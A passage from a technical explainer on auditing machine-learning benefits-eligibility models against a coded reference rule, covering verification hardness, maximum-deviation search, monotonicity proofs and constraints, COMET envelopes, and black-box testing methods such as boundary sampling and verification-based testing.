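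Rounding matters when a score is very close to the threshold. Suppose a model copies R exactly for people living alone, with the score 1.5 − u. Its score at the limit is exactly 0, so a small rounding error could create an apparent violation or hide a real one. If incomes are whole dollars, the agency can lower the approval threshold from 0 to −0.0005, which is equivalent to half a dollar of income. This changes no decisions, since an income of 1,501 dollars still scores −0.001, but it gives every eligible person a margin.

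### Why no method is fast for every network

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) classifies checks of this kind as *co-NP-complete*. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Checking the strictness bound is a co-NP problem if R consists of linear conditions, because a single violation disproves the bound. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Nobody knows a method that solves any co-NP-complete problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

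The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm's network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it works in three steps:

1. Pairs of ReLU units calculate a value from 0 to 1 for each variable and for its negation.
2. Another pair of units for each clause adds up its three values and caps the total at 1.
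3. The output adds up the clauses, so it counts how many are satisfied.

Rounding each input between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1 never lowers the count. If there are k clauses, g = ReLU(count − (k − 1)) is therefore 0 for every input when the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 when there is a solution.

Now let R approve every input and let M's score be 0.5 − g. M then denies some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast and complete checker for the strictness bound would solve every such puzzle quickly.

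A similar construction shows that checking monotonicity is also co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which earlier work had already established. Wurm adds an input t, from 0 to 1, requires that the output never fall as t rises, and uses the output ReLU(g − t). If g is 0 everywhere, the output is always 0, so the network is monotonic in t. Otherwise the output falls as t rises for some inputs, and monotonicity fails. Checking whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is co-NP-complete too. For networks with smooth S-shaped functions instead of ReLU, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as a class of problems about polynomial equations over the real numbers, which researchers believe are harder than co-NP-complete problems.

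These results describe the worst case. One competition benchmark has 100 networks built from logic puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 networks.

### What this means for small and large models

An agency should attempt a proof if its model uses a few numerical facts and a few hundred ReLU units. The competition results make success plausible but don't guarantee it. If the verifier runs out of time on some queries, its results for the completed ones are still valid. For the household rule, an agency might prove the bound for 14 of the 16 combinations of h and e, then concentrate its testing on the other two.

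The agency can also choose a model that is easier to verify. Some training methods produce networks whose scores are easier to bound, and a smaller network may be worth a slight loss of accuracy if it allows a proof.

The bound is harder to prove for large models. The highest-ranked tool failed to solve 77 of the 200 transformer problems, even though those transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and each problem covered only tiny changes to one image. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters. They read text, so the encoder would also have to write a condition on the text that defines the set of case files R approves.

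### Measuring the largest gap from a reference model

Some models have a structure that makes the worst case easy to find. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding the *maximum deviation* of a model f from a trusted reference model f₀:

the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and C, the *certification set*, contains every input the model could receive, however unlikely. The outputs are scores or probabilities, because comparing two yes-or-no answers shows only whether they differ.

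Wei and colleagues count differences in both directions, but the strictness bound concerns only cases where M is stricter than R. D can be the amount by which M's score falls below the approval threshold when R approves, and 0 otherwise. The bound then holds if the maximum of D is 0.

If M and R are both single decision trees, each leaf covers a box of cases and gives them all the same output. The calculation only has to compare leaves whose boxes overlap. With 50 leaves in one tree and 20 in the other, that is at most 1,000 comparisons.

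An additive model computes its score by adding a separate contribution from each fact. Within a box where R's answer is constant, the lowest total is the sum of the lowest contributions, so the work of finding it grows in proportion to the number of facts.

The household rule divides into such boxes. If e = 0, there is one box for each household size, containing incomes up to L(h). If e = 1, there is one for each household size and whole-dollar medical cost, containing incomes up to L(h) + m. That makes 8 + 16,008 = 16,016 boxes, which a computer can check almost instantly.

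Suppose M's score is L(h) − y + 0.5m, so it counts only half of medical costs. M has no violations for households without an elderly or disabled member. For other households, the lowest score in each box is −0.5m, at the highest income R approves. The worst shortfall is therefore 1,000 dollars, for example for a disabled person living alone with an income of 3,500 dollars and medical costs of 2,000 dollars.

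In a tree ensemble, a case reaches one leaf in every tree, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Wei and colleagues build up combinations one tree at a time, keeping only leaves that overlap. For each partial combination, they assume that every remaining tree contributes its worst compatible leaf, which gives an upper limit on the deviation, whereas a completed combination gives a deviation that occurs.

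The search can stop at any time, and the maximum deviation will lie between the current lower and upper limits. If the upper limit falls to 0, the strictness bound holds. If a completed combination has a positive deviation, it contains a violation. In an experiment on census income data, the upper limit for a random forest decreased as the number of trees grew.

The search also returns the cases where the deviation is largest. On the same census data, the researchers used it to find that an additive model gave an oddly low score to people with capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars, probably an artefact of the training data.

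Their mortgage example shows how this approach differs from the strictness bound. The reference model was a decision tree for approving applications, which the researchers assumed experts had judged sensible. The new model was additive. Among cases where the new model was more favorable than the tree, the largest gap was for applicants with debts above 52% of income. The tree gave them a low probability of approval, but the new model gave a lot of weight to their requests for preapproval. The researchers suggested that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction here, whereas the strictness bound would allow the new model's extra approvals.

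In the other direction, the tree gave everyone in one group a 65% probability of approval. The new model was much less favourable to applicants in that group with low incomes, cheap properties and loans as large as the property's value. The researchers thought an expert might prefer the new model because it distinguished between applicants whom the tree treated alike. But if the tree were a binding minimum that approved the whole group, every denial by the new model within it would be a violation, even if the denial seemed sensible.

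## Monotonicity: what it proves about the bound and how to check it

An agency that wants to rely on a few anchor cases has to establish that M is monotone over the whole range of cases.

Each feature must first have a favourable direction, such as lower income or higher medical costs in the household rule. M is monotone in a feature if changing that feature in its favourable direction, with all else equal, never turns an approval into a denial.

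Most research uses a stricter definition, which requires that the score behind the decision never fall when the feature improves. A monotone score gives monotone decisions if the approval threshold is the same for every case. The reverse does not hold, because a score can dip without crossing the threshold.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) defines monotonicity for several features at once. A model f is monotone in a group of features if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every pair of cases x and x′ where x′ is at least as favourable in every feature in the group and identical in the rest. A change in several features can be made one feature at a time, so it is enough to check each feature separately over the whole range.

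Checking each feature separately around a single case can miss violations of monotonicity. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict reoffending from 13 facts about a person, four of which should only ever raise the risk score. For one person in the data, the score moved the right way when any one of the four changed alone, but the wrong way when they changed together. Similarly, in a benefits model, a lower income and higher medical costs might each leave an approval in place, while both together lead to a denial. A single-feature check would find this failure from a different starting case, such as the household with the lower income, which loses its approval when its medical costs rise.

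These definitions all describe *weak* monotonicity, because they hold the other features fixed. The *strong* version drops that condition, so anyone with a lower income would have to do at least as well as anyone with a higher one. R fails the strong version because it approves a household of three with an income of 2,400 dollars and denies a person living alone on 2,000. Most rules with more than one criterion would fail for the same reason, so "monotone" means the weak version from here on.

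### A monotone model can still be too strict

Network A from the previous section violates the bound even though it is monotone, since its score never rises with income.

Network B meets the bound even though its score is not monotone and falls, then rises again, as income increases. Decisions can also be non-monotone without breaking the bound, if the inconsistency affects only cases that R denies.

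The same gap appears in a trained model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* includes an additive model of ground movement in earthquakes, with monotone constraints on all four of its features. Under one safety rule, the model must not predict movement where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The solver found a site at 5.003 metres where the model predicted movement with a probability of 50.3%. The constraints fixed the direction of each feature's effect, but not where the score crossed the threshold.

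### Testing only the cases that barely qualify

A *minimal eligible case* is a case that R approves but would deny if any feature were less favourable. These cases connect monotonicity to the bound:

If M is monotone in every feature and approves every minimal eligible case, then M approves every case that R approves.

The proof starts from any case R approves and makes it worse:

1. If the case is not minimal, at least one feature can become less favourable without R denying the case. Make that change.
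2. Repeat. Each feature has a limited number of values and only ever moves in one direction, so the process must stop, and it stops at a minimal eligible case.
3. M approves that minimal case. The original case is at least as favourable in every feature, so M approves it too.

For example, R approves a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,400 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars. R would still approve it at an income of 2,800 dollars, but would then deny it if it had one more dollar of income, one dollar less in medical costs, one fewer person or no disability status. The case at 2,800 dollars is therefore minimal. If M is monotone and approves that case, M also approves the household at 2,400 dollars.

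If the model denies a minimal case, it violates the bound, because R approves that case. For a monotone model, testing the minimal cases is therefore enough to determine whether the bound holds.

The household rule has two kinds of minimal case in whole dollars:

- With e = 0, income is exactly L(h) and medical costs are 0. There is one such case for each household size, which makes 8.
- With e = 1, income is exactly L(h) + m, for medical costs from 1 to 2,000 dollars. That makes 8 × 2,000 = 16,000. Cases with no medical costs drop out, because those households would still qualify without an elderly or disabled member.

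The total is 16,008, compared with 224,144,016 possible cases. The table applies the test to models from earlier sections.

| Model | Monotone? | Minimal cases it denies | Eligible cases it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never subtracts medical costs | Yes | 16,000 | 16,008,000 |
| Subtracts them for every household, but only if they are 400 dollars or more | Yes | 3,192 | 638,400 |
| Subtracts them for every household | Yes | 0 | 0 |
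| Follows R except in one small faulty region | No | 0 | 10,000 |

The last model passes all 16,008 tests but still denies 10,000 eligible cases, which is why the test needs both parts. The model's faulty region starts at medical costs of 251 dollars and ends at an income of 2,750 dollars. A household of three with costs of 251 dollars is minimal only at an income of 2,751 dollars, so the tests miss this region.

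If an agency can prove only that M is monotone in income, it can still test M at the highest income R approves for each combination of household size, disability status and medical costs. That takes 8 × 2 × 2,001 = 32,016 runs, only twice as many.

How much monotonicity shortens the check for larger rules depends on how the features interact. In the earlier example, adding three dollar amounts raised the time for an exhaustive check to about 57,000 years. If each amount had a fixed limit, such as savings of at most 1,000 dollars, every minimal case would have all three at their limits, so there would still be only 16,008 minimal cases. If the amounts were further costs subtracted from income, each one would multiply the number of minimal cases, because the highest permitted income would depend on their total. In that case, a solver could search the minimal cases without listing them.

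Minimal cases might not exist if amounts are not rounded. For example, a rule that requires an income below 2,500 dollars has no highest qualifying income unless incomes are rounded to whole dollars or cents.

### Rules that are not monotone

Suppose the household rule covered only applicants aged 18 to 24. An applicant would become eligible at 18 and lose eligibility at 25, so neither a higher nor a lower age is always favourable. If a developer required M never to withdraw an approval as age rises, approving an 18-year-old would force M to approve an otherwise identical 70-year-old. The developer can avoid this by leaving age unconstrained and testing the minimal cases at each of the seven eligible ages, for a total of 7 × 16,008 = 112,056 cases.

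A *benefit cliff* is a point where one more dollar of earnings ends a whole payment. A cliff at R's own income limit is not a problem, because earning less still never hurts an applicant. But earning less can hurt when R counts another benefit as income. Suppose people living alone receive a housing allowance of 400 dollars if they earn 1,200 dollars or less, and R counts the allowance towards its limit of 1,500. R denies someone who earns 1,200 dollars, because their counted income is 1,600, while someone who earns 1,201 loses the allowance and qualifies.

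The proof above doesn't depend on R being monotone, so a monotone M that approves the minimal cases still meets the bound even when R is not monotone. But such an M has to approve everyone who earns up to 1,500 dollars, including those between 1,101 and 1,200 whom R denies. An agency with an upper limit on leniency may not accept that. A model that copied R exactly would meet the bound but fail a check of monotonicity in earnings. In this example the agency can avoid both problems by giving M the counted income as a single feature, because R is monotone in counted income.

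### Two copies of the model in one query

Monotonicity compares two cases, so the most direct check puts M into the solver's query twice. For income, the query asks for two cases x and x′ such that:

- both lie in the agreed range
- x′ has a lower income than x and is otherwise identical
- M approves x
- M denies x′.

If no such pair exists, M is monotone in income. The agency repeats the query for each other feature. Wurm points out that existing tools for checking ordinary properties of networks can decide monotonicity without modification.

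*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) uses three copies of the model because it does not fix the direction in advance. Its models use probabilities to represent how facts depend on one another. The check tests whether the decision changes at most once as a feature increases, and two copies cannot reveal a sequence such as approve, deny, approve. An agency can read the direction from R, so it needs only two copies.

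They pair this with a query for if-then rules, which checks whether every case that meets certain thresholds gets a given decision. This query needs only one copy of the model and has the same form as the strictness bound, where the "if" part is R's conditions for approval.

Searching over pairs can be slow. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a network with three layers of 12 units that predicted cars' fuel economy. Finding the pair that most violated monotonicity in one feature took 48 minutes.

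### Checking slopes instead of pairs

Liu and colleagues avoid the second copy by checking the slope of the score. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, each unit adds a fixed amount to the slope while it is on and nothing while it is off. In network B, the first unit contributes −1 and the second +2. The score should never rise with income, so the solver looks for the largest slope:

- below 500 dollars, both units are off and the slope is 0
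- from 500 to 1,000 dollars, only the first is on and the slope is −1
- above 1,000 dollars, both are on and the slope is +1.

The largest slope is +1, so B's score is not monotone. For network A the largest slope is 0, which proves that it is.

The solver must also exclude impossible combinations. If only B's second unit were on, the slope would be +2, but that would require an income both above 1,000 dollars and below 500. The method therefore uses a mixed-integer program like the one in the previous section. Even if the solver runs out of time, it may have found a limit on the slope tight enough to prove monotonicity.

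With 100 units in the first layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine. Deeper networks are much harder to check because the slope depends on every path through the layers. For three hidden layers of 20 units each, the researchers expected solvers to fail within an hour.

They divide a deep network into pairs of layers and check each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, the whole network is too. A monotone network can still fail this test, because two pairs that both reverse the direction can cancel out. They therefore train the network to pass, adding a penalty whenever the slope has the wrong sign at randomly chosen points. If the finished network fails the check, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

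A quicker test multiplies the weights along each path from a monotone feature to the output and requires every product to be non-negative. It would have rejected networks that the mixed-integer method certified. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products.

### Checking a tree ensemble one tree at a time

You can also check monotonicity one tree at a time if the model is a tree ensemble that adds up its trees' scores. If every tree's score moves in the right direction or stays level when a feature changes, the total does too.

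*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* proved that stronger shaking never lowered the predicted risk in an ensemble of 100 trees. The direct query, with two copies of the whole ensemble, took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately took 100 queries and 0.6 seconds in total, and gave the same answer.

This test is also sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a benefits model adds two trees:

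- tree 1: if y ≤ 2,000 then 0, else 1
- tree 2: if y ≤ 2,000 then 3, else 0.

Tree 1 favours the higher income, so it fails. But the total is 3 for lower incomes and 1 for higher ones, so the ensemble is monotone. When a tree fails, the agency must therefore run the direct query to find out whether the ensemble is monotone.

All 100 trees passed in the study because the developer had imposed the monotonicity constraint during training. The unconstrained ensemble was not monotone. Within a second, the solver found a case where raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g, with the other features fixed, lowered the predicted risk.

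### Models that are monotone by design

An agency that trains its own model can choose a type that is always monotonic. The simplest is a network with no negative weights and with activation functions that never decrease. If every input is coded so that higher values are better, improving an input can't lower any unit's value, so it can't lower the score.

One ReLU unit of this kind is enough to reproduce the household rule:

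score = L(h) − y + ReLU(m − 2,000(1 − e)).

If e = 1, the unit returns m. If e = 0, its input is at most 0, so it returns 0. The score is at least 0 exactly when R approves. Income enters as −y so that a higher input is better, which makes every weight positive.

Liu and colleagues note that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex. If the score rises with medical costs, each extra dollar must raise it by at least as much as the one before. Such a network could not learn a rule that caps the deduction at 1,000 dollars. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, avoids this by using S-shaped activation functions. An older alternative, the min-max network, takes the largest value within each of several groups of linear formulas and then the smallest of those results. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds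 on that design with Max-Monotone Networks and proves that they can approximate monotone functions in general.

The tree-ensemble libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost have built-in monotonicity constraints. They enforce these by restricting which splits a tree may use and which values its leaves may take (Koklev, 2025, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*).

The guarantee covers only the features the model receives. If software calculates those features from raw records, that calculation must also be monotone, because a later model cannot repair a violation introduced earlier, as Tan points out. Average income over three months meets this requirement, but the change in income since last month does not, because a lower income last month makes the change larger.

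### Correcting a model's answers with COMET

Sivaraman and colleagues developed a tool called COMET that makes an existing ReLU network monotone without changing its weights. It replaces the model's score with one of two *envelopes*:

- The upper envelope gives a case the highest score that the model gives to it or to any less favourable case.
- The lower envelope gives a case the lowest score that the model gives to it or to any more favourable case.

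The upper and lower envelopes are both monotone, but only the upper envelope suits the strictness bound. It never lowers a score, so it can only remove denials, whereas the lower envelope can only add them.

The model with the small faulty region denies a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars, but approves the same household with costs of 240 dollars. The upper envelope approves both, because the model approved the less favourable case. It corrects all 10,000 wrongful denials in the same way. The lower envelope instead denies both, and the number of eligible cases denied rises to 20,100.

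These roles apply when a high score favours the applicant. If the score measures risk, as in most credit models, the lower envelope removes denials instead.

The upper envelope cannot correct a model that is already monotone and too strict. For example, if a model never subtracts medical costs, none of its approvals can extend to the households it wrongly denies. But the envelope guarantees the monotonicity that the proof requires, so an agency that uses it only has to confirm the minimal cases.

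COMET calculates the envelope only when a new case arrives. The solver changes only the monotone features and searches for the less favourable case with the highest score. If there are several monotone features, it must search them jointly, because combining separate searches can give a score that is not monotone. An agency that only approves or denies needs this search only when M denies someone, and any less favourable case that M approves is enough to reverse the denial.

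The researchers tested COMET on four public datasets, using three-layer networks with 12 or 16 units per layer. The original networks were often far from monotone. For a heart disease model, 99% of test cases had a counterexample in blood pressure or cholesterol. For an income model, 20% had one in weekly working hours and 1% had one in capital gains.

The envelopes barely affected accuracy, which stayed at about 85% for heart disease and 84% for income. For fuel economy, the mean squared error was 9.33 before and between 9.19 and 9.63 after, depending on the features. Each prediction took a few extra seconds, and the delay grew with network size. That would be acceptable for most benefit applications. However, the experiments used whichever envelope fitted the training data best, so an agency that copied the procedure might end up with the one that adds denials.

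COMET can also retrain the network on its own counterexamples. This reduced the number of counterexamples in the test data by 62% on average and improved accuracy on some datasets, but did not guarantee monotonicity. For approve-or-deny tasks, each counterexample gets the same label as the training case that led to it. With benefits records, this could spread past mistakes. If staff wrongly denied a household, a version of that household with a stronger claim would enter the training data as another denial.

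### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained tree ensembles on five public datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The table shows the average relative loss across the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC |
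|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The largest loss for any single library was 2.9%, and one constrained model on the German data did slightly better than its unconstrained counterpart. The loss seems to depend on how many features are constrained relative to the amount of data, though five datasets are too few to be sure. On the Polish data, the predicted probabilities worsened more than the rankings did, with a standard measure of probability error rising by about 13%.

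Constraints in the wrong direction reduced AUC much more. With XGBoost, reversing the constraints raised the average loss of AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on Give Me Some Credit from 0.2% to 21.2%. Koklev recommends constraining only features whose direction is well supported, and not those such as age that may have a U-shaped effect.

Correct constraints can also reduce accuracy by much more. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, constraining three of four features reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. None of the 33 models in that study both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied all of its safety rules. The data came from a single earthquake, and some of the unconstrained models' accuracy may have come from patterns that made no physical sense.

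A benefits agency should interpret such losses carefully, because it usually measures accuracy against past decisions. If staff denied some households that R approves, a model that corrects those mistakes will appear less accurate.

Later work suggests that discarding features can be a large part of the performance loss from making a model monotonic. In Tan's tests on card data from 458,913 American Express customers, an unconstrained model using 188 columns scored 0.783 on a measure of how well it identified defaulters. Keeping only the 87 columns with a clear direction, and constraining all of them, lowered the score by about 0.014. Keeping only fifteen summary columns lowered it by about 0.090. The unconstrained model's predictions moved in the wrong direction in 9% to 15% of tests that raised one feature, and the constrained models' predictions never did.

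An agency can keep features that have no clear direction and still establish the strictness bound. It can leave those features unconstrained and test the minimal cases for each combination of their values, as with age, as long as there are few enough combinations to run.

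## Searching for violations when the model is a black box

The proofs in the last two sections require the model's parameters, which an outside auditor often cannot see. The auditor can only submit cases and read M's answers. If the auditor has a coded reference policy, getting R's answers takes almost no effort, so the effort of the search depends on the number of queries to M.

Some systems return a score with each answer. The auditor then looks for

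the lowest score M gives to any x in X with R(x) = approve.

If that score is below M's approval threshold, the case is a violation. Attackers who want to change a classifier's answer face a similar problem. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker sees only scores and has a fixed number of queries to find a small change to the input that works. The auditor has more freedom, because a violation anywhere among the eligible cases counts.

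The search is harder when M returns only approve or deny. A household one dollar under M's income limit then gets the same answer as one $2,000 under it, so the auditor cannot tell whether the search is getting closer to a denial. One remedy is to fix the other facts and find the highest income M approves by repeatedly halving the range. For the household rule this takes 13 queries, assuming that M switches from approve to deny only once as income rises. The difference between M's income limit and R's can then replace the score, but each value takes 13 queries instead of one. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran an attack that relies only on the model's decisions, but they tested it on just part of their benchmark because it needed so much computation.

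### How many queries random sampling needs

The simplest search draws every fact independently, with each whole-dollar value equally likely. A model that ignores medical costs wrongly denies 7.1% of all possible cases, so the auditor would need 14 queries on average to find a violation, and 41 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Nearly half of those queries would go to cases that R denies, which cannot be violations. If the auditor discards these cases before querying M, the hit rate rises to 13.3%, and 21 queries give the same 95% chance. The verifier built by Khedr and colleagues has a similar step. Before attempting a proof, it samples points that meet the input conditions and checks them for a counterexample.

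When few random cases meet the conditions, building the conditions into the search works better than discarding cases afterwards. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues illustrates this. They looked for small changes to loan records that would flip a neural network's prediction. When they searched freely and then discarded records that broke the data's rules, such as the formula for loan instalments, they were left with an average of 3.7 usable records. When the search enforced the instalment formula at every step and changed only the fields a borrower could influence, it produced an average of 2,832.3. Their search used the network's internals, but a black-box search can also waste effort on cases that will be discarded.

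The auditor can also sample along R's boundary by choosing the household size, disability status and medical costs at random and then setting income to the highest amount R approves. The resulting cases are nearly the same as the minimal eligible cases from the previous section. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) notes that many software faults lie near boundaries where a program's behaviour should change. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto report in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) that an early study found random testing more effective than boundary testing, but that later studies favoured boundary testing.

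The table gives the average number of queries needed to find a first violation in three of the earlier models. In the last column, income is a random amount from 0 to 499 dollars below the highest income that R approves.

| Fault in M | All cases | Eligible cases only | Highest eligible income | Up to 499 dollars below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores medical costs | 14 | 7.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Ignores medical costs below 400 dollars | 351 | 188 | 10 | 25 |
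| Denies 10,000 eligible cases in one small region | 22,414 | 12,009 | Never finds one | 1,601 |

Sampling exactly on the boundary finds the first two faults fastest but can never find the third, because that fault's region stops just short of the boundary. An auditor who does not know what kind of fault to expect should therefore sample some cases on the boundary, some near it and some from the eligible cases in general.

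If nobody has coded R, the auditor can search for M's decision boundary instead. Dobslaw and colleagues search for pairs of inputs that are close together but have very different outputs. They rank each pair by the distance between its outputs divided by the distance between its inputs. For approve-or-deny decisions, the highest-ranked pairs are the closest ones with opposite answers. An expert can then judge whether the denied case in each pair qualifies under R.

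### Adaptive random testing

*Adaptive random testing* spreads the tests out, on the theory that failures cluster together. If a case passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be somewhere else. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original version:

1. Run M on one random case.
2. Generate several random candidates without running M on them.
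3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest case already tested.
4. Run M on the candidate for which that distance is largest, then return to step 2.

For the household rule, the auditor would first put the facts on a common scale, because otherwise one more person in the household would count the same as one more dollar of income. The auditor would then draw only eligible candidates.

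The value of adaptive random testing is disputed. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults. They found the method highly inefficient once they counted the time spent calculating distances. With a small, fixed number of tests, it was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that he would not believe conclusions drawn from artificial faults.

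The time spent calculating distances matters less to an auditor than it did in that study. With ten candidates at each step, 1,000 tests require about five million distance calculations, which is little work for a computer. The extra computation is hard to justify if the program under test answers in microseconds, but worthwhile if each query means filling in a web form. The more serious objection is that the benefit is small. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works best when failures are rare and form a few compact regions, and when there are few input features. The small faulty region in the table fits that description.

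### Following the score downhill

If M returns a score, the auditor can use *local search*, which starts from an eligible case, tries small changes and keeps those that lower the score. The tax-software search described earlier worked similarly.

Suppose M ignores medical costs and its score is L(h) − y, with approval at 0 or above. The search starts from a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,400 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars. The score is 100. Raising the income to 2,500 dollars lowers the score to 0, and raising it to 2,600 dollars lowers the score to −100, so M denies the household. R still approves it because the net income is 2,300 dollars, so the search has found a violation in two moves.

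The same search gets stuck if the household has no elderly or disabled member. It reaches an income of 2,500 dollars and a score of 0, but any higher income would make the household ineligible. Adding a disabled member or raising the medical costs would be a step toward a violation, but M uses neither fact, so neither change lowers the score and the search rejects both. The auditor can restart from other random eligible cases, more than half of which include an elderly or disabled member. Local search also does little to help find a small faulty region if the scores around it don't fall toward it.

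### Searching a copy of the model with a solver

A solver cannot examine a black box, but it can examine a simpler model that imitates one. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call this *verification-based testing*. They used it to look for failures of monotonicity, but it needs only a small change for the strictness bound:

1. Run M on a set of mostly random cases and record its answers.
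2. Fit a decision tree to those answers.
3. Ask a solver for a case that R approves and the tree denies.
4. Ask for more such cases by ruling out values or branches that the solver has already used.
5. Run M on all of them. If M denies one, it is a violation.
6. Otherwise, add the cases where M and the tree disagree to the training data, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

Suppose again that M ignores medical costs. Among the households of three in the first sample, the highest income M approved was 2,430 dollars and the lowest it denied was 2,530, so the tree places the cut-off at 2,480. The solver returns a household with no elderly or disabled member and an income of 2,490 dollars. The tree denies it, but R and M both approve it, so it is not a violation. Adding that case to the sample and refitting the tree moves the cut-off to 2,510 dollars. An eligible household of three above that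 income must have medical costs to subtract, so the solver might now return one with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and costs of 300. M denies it, which confirms the violation.

The original experiment tested 90 models for monotonicity, produced by nine training algorithms on ten public datasets. In an income dataset, for example, more education or longer working hours should never lower the prediction. Eight algorithms had no monotonicity constraints, and the ninth was LightGBM with its constraints switched on. The researchers compared their method with adaptive random testing and with *property-based testing*, which generates random inputs that meet a stated condition and checks the outputs. Each method could try about 1,000 test pairs per model, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times.

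| Models tested | Verification-based testing | Adaptive random testing | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |
| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 random forests | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 LightGBM models with constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of the models each method proved non-monotone. Every detection was genuine, because it was confirmed on the real model. The two LightGBM failures are a reason to test a model even when its training was supposed to guarantee monotonicity, although the library may have changed in the years since.

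Verification-based testing was also faster than the other methods and needed fewer test pairs, but that count excludes the queries used to train the first tree, which an auditor would also have to run. Those queries can also find violations. If M ignores medical costs, 1,000 random cases would include about 71 violations, and the auditor would not need a tree. The solver is more useful for rarer faults.

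Nine models passed verification-based testing even though another method found a failure in them. All nine came from two datasets on which accuracy was low, and the trees seem to have imitated the models poorly. For seven of the 90 models, the solver found no counterexample in the first tree, so the search stopped.

Finding no counterexample in the tree does not prove that M has no violations. Suppose M has the small faulty region and none of the sampled cases fall inside it. A tree that copies R exactly would agree with every recorded answer. The solver would correctly report that the tree has no violations, even though M denies 10,000 eligible cases.

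### Other kinds of copy

A later tool, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), extended the method to any property of the form "if the inputs meet this condition, the outputs must meet that one", which includes the strictness bound. The user can choose a decision tree or a small neural network as the copy, and the tool provides direct evidence that this choice matters.

One experiment used networks trained to read handwritten digits, with a trigger planted so that any image with certain pixel values should get a particular answer, such as 4. The tool searched for images that contained the trigger but got a different answer. It found one in every run when the copy was a neural network. When the copy was a tree, it succeeded in at most 20% of runs for any trigger, and in none when the training data contained more planted examples.

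The tree sometimes worked better than the neural copy. In tests on German credit data, the tool searched for pairs of applicants who differed only in gender but got different predictions. For one classifier designed to be fair, it found about 121 such pairs on average using the tree and none using the neural copy. The result was reversed for another classifier, where only the neural copy led to any pairs, about 20. An auditor with the resources should therefore try both.

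Researchers use a similar loop for software whose response depends on earlier inputs, such as network protocols. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested it on 77 benchmark models. When the whole system could be learned, checking every intermediate copy found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to finish the copy first and then check it. They also compared every answer with the specification as it arrived, so a violation among the training queries ended the search immediately. An auditor can check each answer against R in the same way.

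### From a denied case to a finding

An automated search can produce cases that no applicant could have. For example, if a benefits record lists both monthly and annual income, the search might change only the monthly figure. M may then deny a record whose income figures contradict each other.

This problem arose at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg that uses a random forest to decide whether customers may overdraw their accounts. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) first tried a standard attack to get risky overdrafts approved. It changed the decision in 75% of cases, but every altered case broke a constraint on the data, so the results were useless. A search that took the constraints into account succeeded for only 8.45% of the real overdrafts, but it still produced thousands of valid cases.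 Both methods looked for wrongful approvals, but searches for wrongful denials can also produce invalid cases.

An agency might dismiss a genuine violation by saying the case is impossible. The auditor can ask which constraint the case breaks and, if that constraint is real, add it to the definition of X.

The next step is to check R for coding mistakes. An expert should decide the case from its facts and the written policy, preferably without seeing R's or M's answer. If the expert denies the case, R needs correcting.

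A confirmed violation may still contain details that have nothing to do with the fault. To remove them, the auditor can compare it with a case that both R and M approve, and copy facts across one at a time. A change stays only if R still approves the violation and M still denies it. Suppose M ignores medical costs and both of these households have a disabled member:

- denied: five people, income 3,700 dollars, medical costs 1,300
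- approved: three people, income 2,400 dollars, medical costs 300.

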